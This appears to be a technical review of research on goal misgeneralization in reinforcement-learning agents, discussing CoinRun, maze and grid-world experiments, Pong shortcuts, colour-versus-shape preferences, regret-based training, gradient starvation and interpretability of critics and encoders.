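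Goal misgeneralization was harder to reduce in the Maze environment. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes with the cheese always in the top right corner, and it still went to that corner when they put the cheese elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained on larger regions did better on mazes with the cheese in any position, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the cheese was no longer always in the corner during training.

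The results may differ from CoinRun's because of how much reward the agent loses when the proxy fails. A mouse that heads for the corner and finds the cheese a few cells away has lost only a few steps, while a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin and stays at the wall gets no reward. If so, an agent would learn less from many levels where the proxy is slightly wrong than from a few where it is badly wrong. Nobody has tested this directly.

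### Keys and Chests

In the corner maze and CoinRun, the proxy goal earned exactly the same reward as the intended one throughout training. The two goals are less closely linked in Keys and Chests, which Langosco and colleagues adapted from the Procgen game Heist. The agent collects keys in a maze and earns a reward only for opening chests, each of which takes one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

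With $K$ keys and $C$ chests, the agent can open at most $\min(K, C)$ chests. This is always $K$ in training, so every key is worth one reward, but it is $C$ in the test, so half of the keys are worthless. The agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

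Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys because keys give more frequent feedback than chests. Value learning could also contribute. On the training levels, an accurate critic should usually predict more reward after the agent picks up a key, and the resulting advantages train the actor to go for keys. This involves no memorization or error by the critic, since keys are valuable on those levels. A critic isn't necessary either, because the rewards that follow a key would train the actor to do the same thing.

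### Choosing training levels by regret

The experiments above rely on a researcher who knows which levels would expose the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether the training method could find such levels itself. They use regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible return on a level $\theta$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training can produce a policy that always goes to the corner if very few levels have the cheese elsewhere. Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest regret when an adversary chooses the mixture of levels $\Lambda$ to make that regret as large as possible. Against the policy that always goes to the corner, the adversary would choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere, where the policy can miss nearly all the available reward.

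Their theorem states that such a policy cannot misgeneralize by much. If training ends within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, then for any mixture of levels in deployment,

$$G(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) \;\le\; \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda) \;\le\; \min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi';\Lambda) + \varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon.$$

The first step holds because the adversary could have chosen the deployment mixture. The second step is the definition of near-optimal training. The last step holds because a policy that sees the whole level can be optimal on every level at once, which makes the minimum zero. In CoinRun the agent sees only part of the level, so the guarantee weakens by a term that depends on the regret that no policy can avoid. The theorem also assumes that the adversary has access to levels that expose the proxy and that the reward on those levels is correct.

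The researchers then trained agents in three small grid-worlds, using PPO and the same type of network in every condition. They varied the share of distinguishing levels, on which the two goals lead to different behaviour, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They also included training sets with no distinguishing levels and sets with only distinguishing levels. The last column of the table shows the approximate share needed for agents to pursue the intended goal under ordinary training.

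| Grid-world | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal when the two goals required different behavior. So the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not always enough.

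The regret-based methods kept a store of levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on those. One method only replayed stored levels, while another, ACCEL, also made small random changes to them. In Cheese in the Corner, all the methods produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. When given the exact regret, which the researchers computed by solving each level, ACCEL succeeded in all three grid-worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. It could also succeed at zero if its random changes could create distinguishing levels.

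Exact regret is usually unavailable, so the researchers also tried an estimate based on the highest return the agent had achieved on a level. This worked badly in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. When a level has only three chests, an agent rarely opens many of them by chance, so the estimate understated how useful the distinguishing levels were. The failure supports the researchers' account, because in this case the method did not select distinguishing levels more often than ordinary sampling did.

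One experiment tested agents on 122 cheese positions in a single maze layout. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels or a better adversary found the cheese in more of these positions, so the goal did not switch from corner to cheese at a single point.

The study's results also bear on memorization, although its authors do not discuss this connection. Ordinary training generated a new batch of levels for every round of PPO, so the agent had almost no chance of seeing a level again. The regret-based methods trained on the same stored levels repeatedly. If memorizing levels were the main cause of the wrong goal, this repetition should have done more harm, but those agents usually pursued the intended goal more reliably. They also trained on a larger share of distinguishing levels, which could have hidden some harm from memorization. Still, agents in ordinary training learned the wrong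 goal even though memorizing a level could help them only within a single round.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The Atari game Pong is an example from outside Procgen and its close relatives. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) measured a correlation of 0.996 between the two heights over 100,000 frames of random play. The figure depends on the set-up, and *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) reports 0.84 for ten random games.

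Delfosse and colleagues noticed the problem in an agent whose decisions they could read as a decision tree. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then tested ordinary PPO agents, which won comfortably in the normal game, by making the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The agents' scores fell to about the level of random play. Agents trained with DQN, which learns only action values, without a separate actor, failed similarly.

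To fix the readable agent, the researchers removed the opponent from its inputs. The new agent could play with the opponent visible or hidden, and its average score in the normal game was 17.5, compared with 17.2 before. The ball alone was therefore enough to play well. The researchers suggest that the earlier agents relied on the opponent's paddle rather than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen, making it a less reliable cue.

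PPO and DQN both learn values, so these results alone cannot rule out value learning as a cause. An older experiment is more informative because it used a method without a critic. Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, trained a Pong agent with REINFORCE, which adjusts the policy directly from the discounted rewards. The agent frequently won against an opponent that always followed the ball, but it did no better than random play against a human or an opponent that followed the ball only half of the time.

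Neuwirth and Riley infer that the agent had used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. They did not test this by hiding the paddle, and the new opponents also produced situations that the agent had never encountered. If their inference is right, the Pong shortcut can arise without value regression or memorized value targets. They later enlarged the ball from 2 to 6 pixels, and an agent trained with the larger ball could compete against a human, which also suggests that the ball's visibility matters.

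The same correlation caused an error in a program that learned without a reward. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml et al., 2025) used symbolic regression, which searches for short formulas that fit data, to recover the rules of Pong from the game's memory. The resulting formula set the opponent's speed equal to the ball's speed. The real rule is that the opponent moves toward the ball, but this takes a more complicated formula, and the search favoured the simpler one.

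The Pong agent clearly learned a shortcut, but it is doubtful that this is goal misgeneralization. When the opponent disappears, the agent plays at random level. This looks like a capability failure because the agent has lost a skill, whereas the CoinRun agent keeps its skills. The Pong agent may have been trying to return the ball all along but learned a poor way of finding it.

### The value targets change with the coin

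In CoinRun, Maze and the grid-worlds, the researchers kept the value loss and changed the levels, and the learned goal changed, so the choice of levels clearly has a large effect. An agent with a value loss on a shared encoder can also still learn to seek the coin, which counts against a strong version of the crowding-out argument. When 2% of levels had randomly placed coins, the critic's incentive to memorize value targets was unchanged in the other 98%, and the encoder still had the capacity to represent the coin.

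It does not follow that value learning is irrelevant, because moving the coin changes the value targets too. Suppose an agent has run past a moved coin and stays at the end wall until the episode times out. Its critic has learned to expect about 10 at the wall, with or without a coin in view. The Monte Carlo target is 0, since no reward follows. With the CoinRun settings of $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, and with the end of the episode still far off, the $\lambda$-return is

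$$V^{\lambda} = 10 - \frac{(1-\gamma)\times 10}{1-\gamma\lambda} = 10 - \frac{0.01}{0.05095} \approx 9.80.$$

The squared error is 100 with the Monte Carlo target and about 0.04 with the bootstrapped one. A critic trained on Monte Carlo targets would therefore learn quickly that a wall without a coin is worthless, while a bootstrapped critic would learn it more slowly, because the zero reward at the time limit affects earlier predictions only gradually. The kind of target could change how many training levels with a moved coin an agent needs to learn to pursue the coin, but none of these experiments varied it.

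Such states may also be more common than the 2% figure suggests. Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent missed about 41% of the moved coins, and episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. If 2% of levels have a moved coin, a similar agent would miss the coin in about 0.8% of its episodes. If an ordinary level takes 100 steps and the agent spends the remaining 900 steps at the wall whenever it misses, those steps make up about 7% of its training data, and each one supplies a value target.

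The 2% result thus has two possible explanations. The actor may have learned about the coin from its own loss, because running past the coin no longer earned a reward, or the new value targets may have trained the shared encoder to represent the coin, which the actor could then use. Repeating the experiment with separate encoders, at several shares of moved coins, would help distinguish these explanations. Agents with separate encoders should need fewer moved coins than agents with a shared one if value gradients hinder coin-seeking, and more if value gradients help.

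## Experiments on which feature an agent takes as its goal

In the coin and corner experiments, the agent could learn to seek either an object or a place. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze experiment to test whether an agent would follow color or shape. In training, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random positions, so it could not rely on location. In the test, each maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there.

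In training, the rewarded object was always both yellow and a line, so either goal was consistent with the reward. The experiment shows which feature the agent adopted as its goal. Value learning could influence the outcome, but so could the starting weights, the way the game draws its objects and the agent's earlier training.

### Colour channels and random seeds

The 89% figure is weaker evidence of a preference for colour than it looks. The game shrinks each image from 512 to 64 pixels a side before the agent receives it. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that the shrinking made the line disappear in about half of the levels, and the gem in about 20%. In many tests the agent may have gone to the gem because it was the only object visible.

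They built a simpler version with 5×5 mazes, no dead ends, and objects in pure colours that always stay visible. This cut training from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes per agent, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object in 80% of tests as a full preference for it.

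The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most of them strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference and still navigated well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. A general preference for colour over shape cannot explain this change, because in both tests the agents chose between a yellow gem and a line of another colour.

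The researchers attribute this to the agents detecting the goal through a single colour channel. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green. On a black background, the objects appear in the channels as follows.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line | nothing |
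| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |

An agent that detects the yellow line through the green channel cannot see a red line, so it goes to the gem. A green line looks to this agent exactly like the yellow line it was trained on. An agent that relies on the red channel has the opposite preferences. Both channels work equally well in training, so the choice is arbitrary.

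To test this, the researchers trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and offered them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Those that favoured the green line over the red one also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56).

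A further 100 agents, which learned to reach a red line on a black background, did not behave as expected. The red line is visible only in the red channel, where a yellow line looks the same, so these agents should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. About half of them pursued the gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek have no explanation for this.

Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

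All these agents learned with PPO, which includes a value loss, yet agents trained the same way ended up with different goals. The value loss therefore did not determine the goal by itself, but it could still have affected it, for example by making agents more likely to use the green channel.

The split between seeds also makes such an effect hard to measure. If half of the agents choose the green line 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time, the standard deviation between runs is 30 percentage points. An experiment with 100 runs per condition could then reliably detect a shift of about 12 points in the average, but detecting a shift of 5 points would take about 560 runs per condition. The problem should be smaller in CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues saw the same proxy goal with every seed they tried.

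### Preferences among 276 pairs of objects

Brown and Young asked whether one can predict an agent's preferences from its training history. Their agents moved through 8×8 mazes to an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. The objects had one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring).

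Some agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and others then trained on a second goal for another 3 million. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward. These variations produced 298 agents. Brown and Young then tested each agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that had never served as goals. They ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

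An agent trained on a single goal might have behaved erratically when faced with two unfamiliar objects. To check, the researchers gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Scores can represent an agent's preferences only if those preferences are consistent. No set of scores fits an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agents' preferences in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs. Most agents therefore had a fairly stable ranking of objects, including ones they had never encountered, which supports describing their behaviour as pursuing a goal.

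Shape generally influenced the rankings more than colour. The cross was the strongest feature and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest. But this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

Brown and Young attribute the advantage of shape to the inductive bias of convolutional networks. That cannot fully explain it, since other networks favour colour. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), a convolutional agent that learned equal numbers of shape words and colour words developed a colour bias. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the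 label perfectly. Three kinds of network relied mostly on colour, with little variation across 10 random initializations. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied mostly on size.

How a game draws its objects probably matters too. Brown and Young's objects each filled a 16×16-pixel cell. In Langosco and colleagues' largest mazes, an object was at most about four pixels, which leaves little shape to recognize.

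Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had earned any reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew in the second stage, and it learned the new feature less strongly. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more and crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

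Networks trained without rewards show a related order effect. Lampinen and colleagues found that training a network on a hard feature before an easy one made the hard feature more prominent in its representation, though the easy one usually still dominated.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young built a small model, which they call latent policy gradients, to predict these preferences from the sequence of training goals. It replaces the 4.8 million parameters of an agent's network with a list of ten numbers $w$, one for each colour and shape. A list $\phi$ of zeros and ones marks which features an object has. The value of the object to the agent is

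$$v(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where the matrix $S$ describes how salient each feature is and how far training on one feature affects the value of another. This $v$ measures how attractive the object is to the agent. It is not the critic's prediction of future reward. When a maze contains only the training goal, the model's probability that the agent reaches it is $\Pi = \sigma(v)$.

The model simulates training by adjusting $w$ to increase

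$$J = \Pi + \tau\,h(\Pi), \qquad h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The first term rewards reaching the goal, and the second keeps the choice from becoming completely certain. The constant $\tau$ sets the balance between them. Differentiating gives the direction of each update:

$$\nabla_w J = (1-\tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,S^{\top}\phi.$$

For example, an agent might train on a red cross, with $\tau = 0.5$, all weights starting at zero, and a diagonal $S$ with 1 for red and 2 for cross. At the start $v = 0$, so the agent reaches the cross half of the time. The factor in front of $S^{\top}\phi$ is $1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and $S^{\top}\phi$ is 1 for red and 2 for cross, so with a step size of 1 the weights become 0.25 and 0.5. Multiplying them by the saliences again gives a value of 0.25 for red and 1.0 for cross. The object's total value is now 1.25, and the probability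 of reaching it rises to 78%.

One update has already made the cross four times as valuable as red, even though both features predicted the reward equally well. Salience enters twice, once in the size of the update and once in the conversion from weights to values. The updates stop when $v = 1/\tau$, which is 2 in this example. If training starts from weights $w_0$ and runs until then, the final weights are

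$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi\cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\; S^{\top}\phi.$$

The numerator is the value the object still lacks. With a salience of 1 for diamond, the formula gives these values.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Red diamond only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

In the last row, red is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, so the red cross is only 1 point short of the required 2. Most of that point goes to the cross feature, which ends up at half the value it reaches when training starts from zero. The second stage doesn't change diamond's value. This agent would later favour a red ring over a blue cross, while an agent trained only on the red cross would favour the blue cross.

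Brown and Young applied the model to real agents by fitting $S$, $\tau$ and a common starting weight (57 numbers in total) to the preferences of all 298 agents. The fitted model closes about nine tenths of the gap between the loss of a random guess and the lowest loss that any model with a separate value for each feature could reach. It correctly predicts the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs.

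In the fitted model, the relative learning rates were 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for both ring and plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Even here, two of the colours, blue and red, had higher rates than one of the shapes, diamond.

The fit was clearly worse when the model used only the last training goal. Using all the goals but ignoring their order made almost no difference to the overall fit. Order mattered more when the researchers fitted the model on agents with one goal and used it to predict agents with two.

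### Where an effect of the critic could hide

The latent policy gradient model predicts preferences well even though it has no term for a critic, the kind of value target, or memorization. This suggests that salience and training history explain much of what agents come to pursue, in line with the rival explanation.

Brown and Young's agents formed preferences for single features even though the experiment gave them little opportunity to memorize value targets. Each episode took place in a new maze, so memorizing a maze could help only during the ten passes that PPO made over each batch of data. The critic also didn't need to recognize a maze to predict its value, because the image showed the whole maze, including the distance to the goal. In CoinRun, by contrast, the coin is off screen for most of a level.

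Value regression may still matter. All 298 agents learned with PPO, and the actor and critic shared a convolutional encoder. If gradients from the value loss caused that encoder to recognize crosses sooner, crosses would have had a stronger effect on behaviour, and the fit would have assigned them a larger entry in $S$. The fitted salience measures the combined effect of the images, the network and both losses.

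The form of the model does not settle the matter either. We could train the same ten weights to predict a constant value of $1/\tau$ for the goal object, using the squared error $\tfrac12(\phi\cdot Sw - 1/\tau)^2$, instead of training them to maximize $J$. The gradient of this error also points along $S^{\top}\phi$, and the updates also stop when $v = 1/\tau$. Value regression and the policy objective therefore end at the same weights if they start from the same weights.

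The equivalence does not hold when training includes a distractor. The policy objective then also lowers the distractor's value, because choosing the distractor takes probability away from the goal. Regression on the goal's value alone would not do this. Fitting both versions to the agents that trained with distractors might show which describes them better, but Brown and Young fitted only the policy version.

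A more direct test would train the same sequences of goals with separate encoders and compare the fitted matrices. If this removed much of the advantage of cross and ring, the value loss would be part of the cause.

Brown and Young name action-value methods such as DQN as important future work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on other algorithms. The researchers collected agents for 17 Atari games, mostly from public repositories, and tested them on modified versions of the games, most of them easier. Agents using DQN, two of its variants, PPO and IMPALA (another actor-critic method) all lost much of their score. The researchers conclude that architecture matters more than the algorithm. But the IMPALA agent, whose score fell least, differed from the others in both architecture and algorithm,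 so its result can't separate the two effects. All five methods also learn values, and a lower score does not show which goal an agent pursued.

Brown and Young also trained each of the 298 agents with only one random seed. They argue that their many similar training sequences serve much the same purpose as multiple seeds, which is reasonable for averages such as the overall strength of the cross. The argument is less convincing for single cases like the blue diamond followed by the red cross, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the seed can reverse a preference.

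### Gradient starvation

Brown and Young's finding that an established preference inhibits a new one resembles gradient starvation, in which learning one feature removes the training signal for another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term and describes a network trained on brightened dog pictures and darkened cat pictures. The network used brightness alone to tell them apart.

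The effect is easy to calculate for a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. If $m$ is the network's score in favour of the correct label, the gradient from an example is proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$. This factor is 0.5 at $m = 0$. If an easy feature raises $m$ to 5, the factor falls to about 0.007, so the training signal for a second feature is about one seventy-fifth of its original size.

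To define starvation precisely, *Gradient Starvation* uses the strength $s_i$ of a feature in the training data and the trained network's response $z_j^*$ to another feature. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

meaning that making one feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. The researchers prove that this happens in a simplified network with two coupled features of unequal strength.

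They also tested it on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agreed with the label in 80–90% of training images but only 10% of test images, and a quarter of the labels were wrong. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test images, well below chance. Replacing the usual penalty on large weights with one on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming too confident, raised the score to 68.4%. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0%, so the shape of the digits was learnable. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the test images, so the improvement may be somewhat inflated.

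A policy loss can starve features of gradient in much the same way. In a softmax policy, the gradient on the score of the chosen action is the advantage times $1 - \pi(a \mid s)$. When the probability of running right increases from 0.5 to 0.99, the second factor falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Other features that would favour running right, such as a coin ahead, then receive about a fiftieth of the earlier gradient for the same advantage. This can happen without a critic, because the advantage can be computed from the rewards alone. PPO's entropy bonus limits the effect by keeping the probability of any one action from getting so close to 1.

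Reinforcement learning can add to the problem because the agent's behaviour determines its future training data. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) shows that this can force an agent to learn one thing at a time, even when learning several at once would be better.

Shortcuts can also dominate without this loss of signal. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses linear networks trained with squared error, the type of loss a critic uses. It splits the learning target into independent components, each learned at a speed set by its own $\lambda_i$. The error in a component shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $t$ the training time, however well the network has learned the others. Features shared by most of the training examples have larger $\lambda_i$, so the network learns them first.

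These features also keep a larger influence after training. Suppose two groups of examples contain a shortcut and each make up 45% of the data, while two groups without it each make up 5%. The groups' centres are at right angles to each other, at distance 1 from the origin. If the variance within the groups is 1, Lim and colleagues' formula gives each shortcut feature a weight of $0.45/1.45 \approx 0.31$ and each of the others $0.05/1.05 \approx 0.05$. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are much closer, at about 0.98 and 0.83. Limiting the network's confidence does not always remove the imbalance, so starvation is not the only cause of shortcuts.

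In ordinary CoinRun levels, once a critic predicts the value correctly from the end wall, using the coin as well would not reduce the squared error. Value regression could therefore favour the same easy feature as the policy loss, even if the critic memorizes no levels. In that case, keeping value gradients out of the actor's encoder would do little to make the agent seek the coin.

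## What the critic and the encoder of misgeneralizing agents represent

The CoinRun agent's critic seems to rely on the end wall. Langosco and colleagues averaged the critic's predicted values over 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The average was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no detectable difference at any stage.

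Testing the coin at every stage matters because very different critics can make the same predictions on the training levels. Let $c$ be 1 when a coin is in view and 0 otherwise, and define $w$ the same way for the end wall. The table lists five invented critics that all predict 9 when neither the coin nor the wall is in view and 10 when both are. These are the only two cases in training, ignoring screens that show just one of them at the edge.

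| Critic | Prediction | Effect of adding a coin mid-level | Effect of removing the coin at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall only | $9 + w$ | 0 | 0 |
| Coin only | $9 + c$ | +1 | −1 |
| Half each | $9 + c/2 + w/2$ | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Either one | $9 + \min(1, c + w)$ | +1 | 0 |
| Coin beside a wall | $9 + cw$ | 0 | −1 |

Only the wall critic has no effect in either column, which is the pattern Langosco and colleagues found. The coin could still have an effect too small to detect, or it could raise the value in some images and lower it in others. But a critic that tracked the coin should have produced a rise wherever a coin appeared, similar to the rise at the end of the level.

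The researchers also made attribution maps, which show how much the critic's output changes when each pixel changes slightly. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The maps also occasionally highlighted coins, enemies and buzzsaws, so the researchers conclude only that the wall appears more important and that the coin may still matter somewhat. They ignored whether a pixel raised or lowered the value because the direction often made no sense, with buzzsaws, for example, sometimes seeming to raise it.

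Since every training level has an end wall, relying on it is a shortcut and not value-target memorization.

### A wall the agent can pass through

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the actor had the same goal as the critic. An agent that seeks the wall should stop there or return after passing through. Their agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, although the critic's output peaked just before the wall, where the coin lies in training. The researchers conclude that the actor learned to move right while the critic learned to value being at the wall.

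This counts against the actor simply copying the critic's goal, but it is weaker evidence against the critic influencing the actor through the advantages. During training, the critic affects the policy loss only by helping to score actions in states the agent has visited. On ordinary levels, a wall critic favours steps to the right all the way to the coin, where the level ends. The agent never gets past the wall, so no advantage estimate could train it to stop there. An actor trained on a wall critic's advantages could therefore learn "move right" just as well as "go to the wall".

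The critic does not affect the agent's actions after training. If training had continued with the permeable wall, the critic's predictions would have started to affect them. Suppose the prediction fell from 10 at the wall to 8 one step beyond it. The one-step error for that move would be $0 + 0.999 \times 8 - 10 \approx -2$, which would make the actor less likely to repeat the move.

Langosco and colleagues point out that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function. Correcting a critic's memorized or misguided predictions might therefore leave the actor's goal unchanged.

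The test provides little evidence about the shared encoder. The critic's behaviour shows that the encoder represents the wall, but an actor that always moves right doesn't need to recognize the wall or the coin. If value gradients had strengthened the encoder's wall feature and weakened its coin feature, the actor would have had a weaker coin signal to learn from and would still have walked through the wall. It is also unsurprising that the actor and critic learned different proxies while sharing an encoder, since Garcin and colleagues found that actors and critics with separate encoders specialize in different information.

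### Value attributions in CoinRun

An earlier CoinRun network did respond to coins. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an agent with PPO on the original version of the game for about 2 billion steps. Its network had five convolutional layers, and the policy and the value came from the same final layer.

The researchers wanted to know which objects raised or lowered the predicted value. Let $A(x)$ be the activations of the third convolutional layer for a screen $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, which turns them into a value. Their method, integrated gradients, assigns each activation a share of the prediction:

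$$\text{attribution} = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha$$

Here $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication. The method scales all the activations up from zero to their actual levels and adds up what each contributes along the way. These contributions sum to $F(A(x)) - F(0)$. The researchers then grouped the layer's channels into a few components, several of which matched objects in the game, including buzzsaws, enemies and coins.

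Coins usually raised the predicted value. In one case, the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, which raised the predicted chance of success from 95% to 98% for a single step. But the shape was next to a wall, so the example is equally consistent with the "coin beside a wall" critic and with one that values coins anywhere.

Hilton and colleagues discuss an ambiguity in how the network assigns value to features that appear together. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both would give similar results on ordinary levels.

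The team that moved the coins also tested this published network on the altered levels. The network ran to the end of the level and hit coins only by accident. A coin feature in the encoder and a critic that responds to it are therefore not enough to make the actor seek coins.

The feature may also have depended on the coin's surroundings. On the altered levels, the coin generally no longer received positive value attribution, and no component clearly picked out coins regardless of context. This evidence is weak because the altered levels came from the Procgen version of the game, which looks slightly different. The team also used those levels to select the components, so it could have missed a coin feature that had little influence on the value.

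Trinh and colleagues found that the penultimate layer of their CoinRun agent did not capture the coin. That would fit a network that detects coins in its middle layers and loses the information in later ones. But the two networks were different, and nobody has traced the coin's representation through all the layers of a single misgeneralizing agent.

Attribution alone does not show that a feature affects behaviour, so Hilton and colleagues also edited the network. They changed one layer's weights to remove the direction $v$ that represents buzzsaws from its input, using the projection $P = I - vv^{\top}/\lVert v\rVert^2$. The share of levels in which the agent died on a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures barely changed. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible, it rose to 32.20%. The edit had about 39% of the effect of invisibility, so the network also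 detects buzzsaws in other ways. They edited only the features for buzzsaws and left-moving enemies. The same edit to the coin feature, on levels with moved coins, would show whether the actor uses that feature at all.

Hilton and colleagues also trained the network on only 100 levels. Its predicted value then rose smoothly as the agent progressed, and the attributions focused on irrelevant background objects. They infer that the network had memorized how many steps remained in each level. Two networks trained this way finished over 99.9% of their training levels but only 62% and 64% of new ones.

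Networks trained on 100,000 levels finished over 99% of new levels. Two researchers rated about 84% of the features they examined in these networks as interpretable, compared with 20% in networks trained on 100 levels. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could partly guess how many levels a network had trained on. Still, this visible kind of memorization had largely faded at 100,000 levels, the number Langosco and colleagues used to train their misgeneralizing agent. The two raters examined only eight features per network, so subtler memorization could have remained.

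### The cheese-tracking channels of a maze agent

For a maze agent, there is better evidence on whether the encoder lacked the intended goal or the policy failed to use it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with PPO on 100,000 mazes. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. In training, the cheese, which was the intended goal, was in the top-right 5×5 squares of the maze.

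The researchers looked at 5,239 mazes with the cheese outside that region and a "decision square", where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them. It was less likely to do so when:

- the cheese was far from the top-right corner
- the path from the decision square to the cheese was long
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was large

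These three distances correctly predicted 82.4% of the outcomes. An agent that sought only cheese would have no reason to consider the straight-line distance once it knew the path's length. The researchers suggest that seeing cheese nearby makes the agent pursue it. In some mazes, the agent goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. A related post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, corrects the team's earlier view that the agent's goals are just a combination of the two.

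A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found 11 channels with high activations at the position of the cheese.

To test whether these channels affect behaviour, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence decisions mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry some other information.

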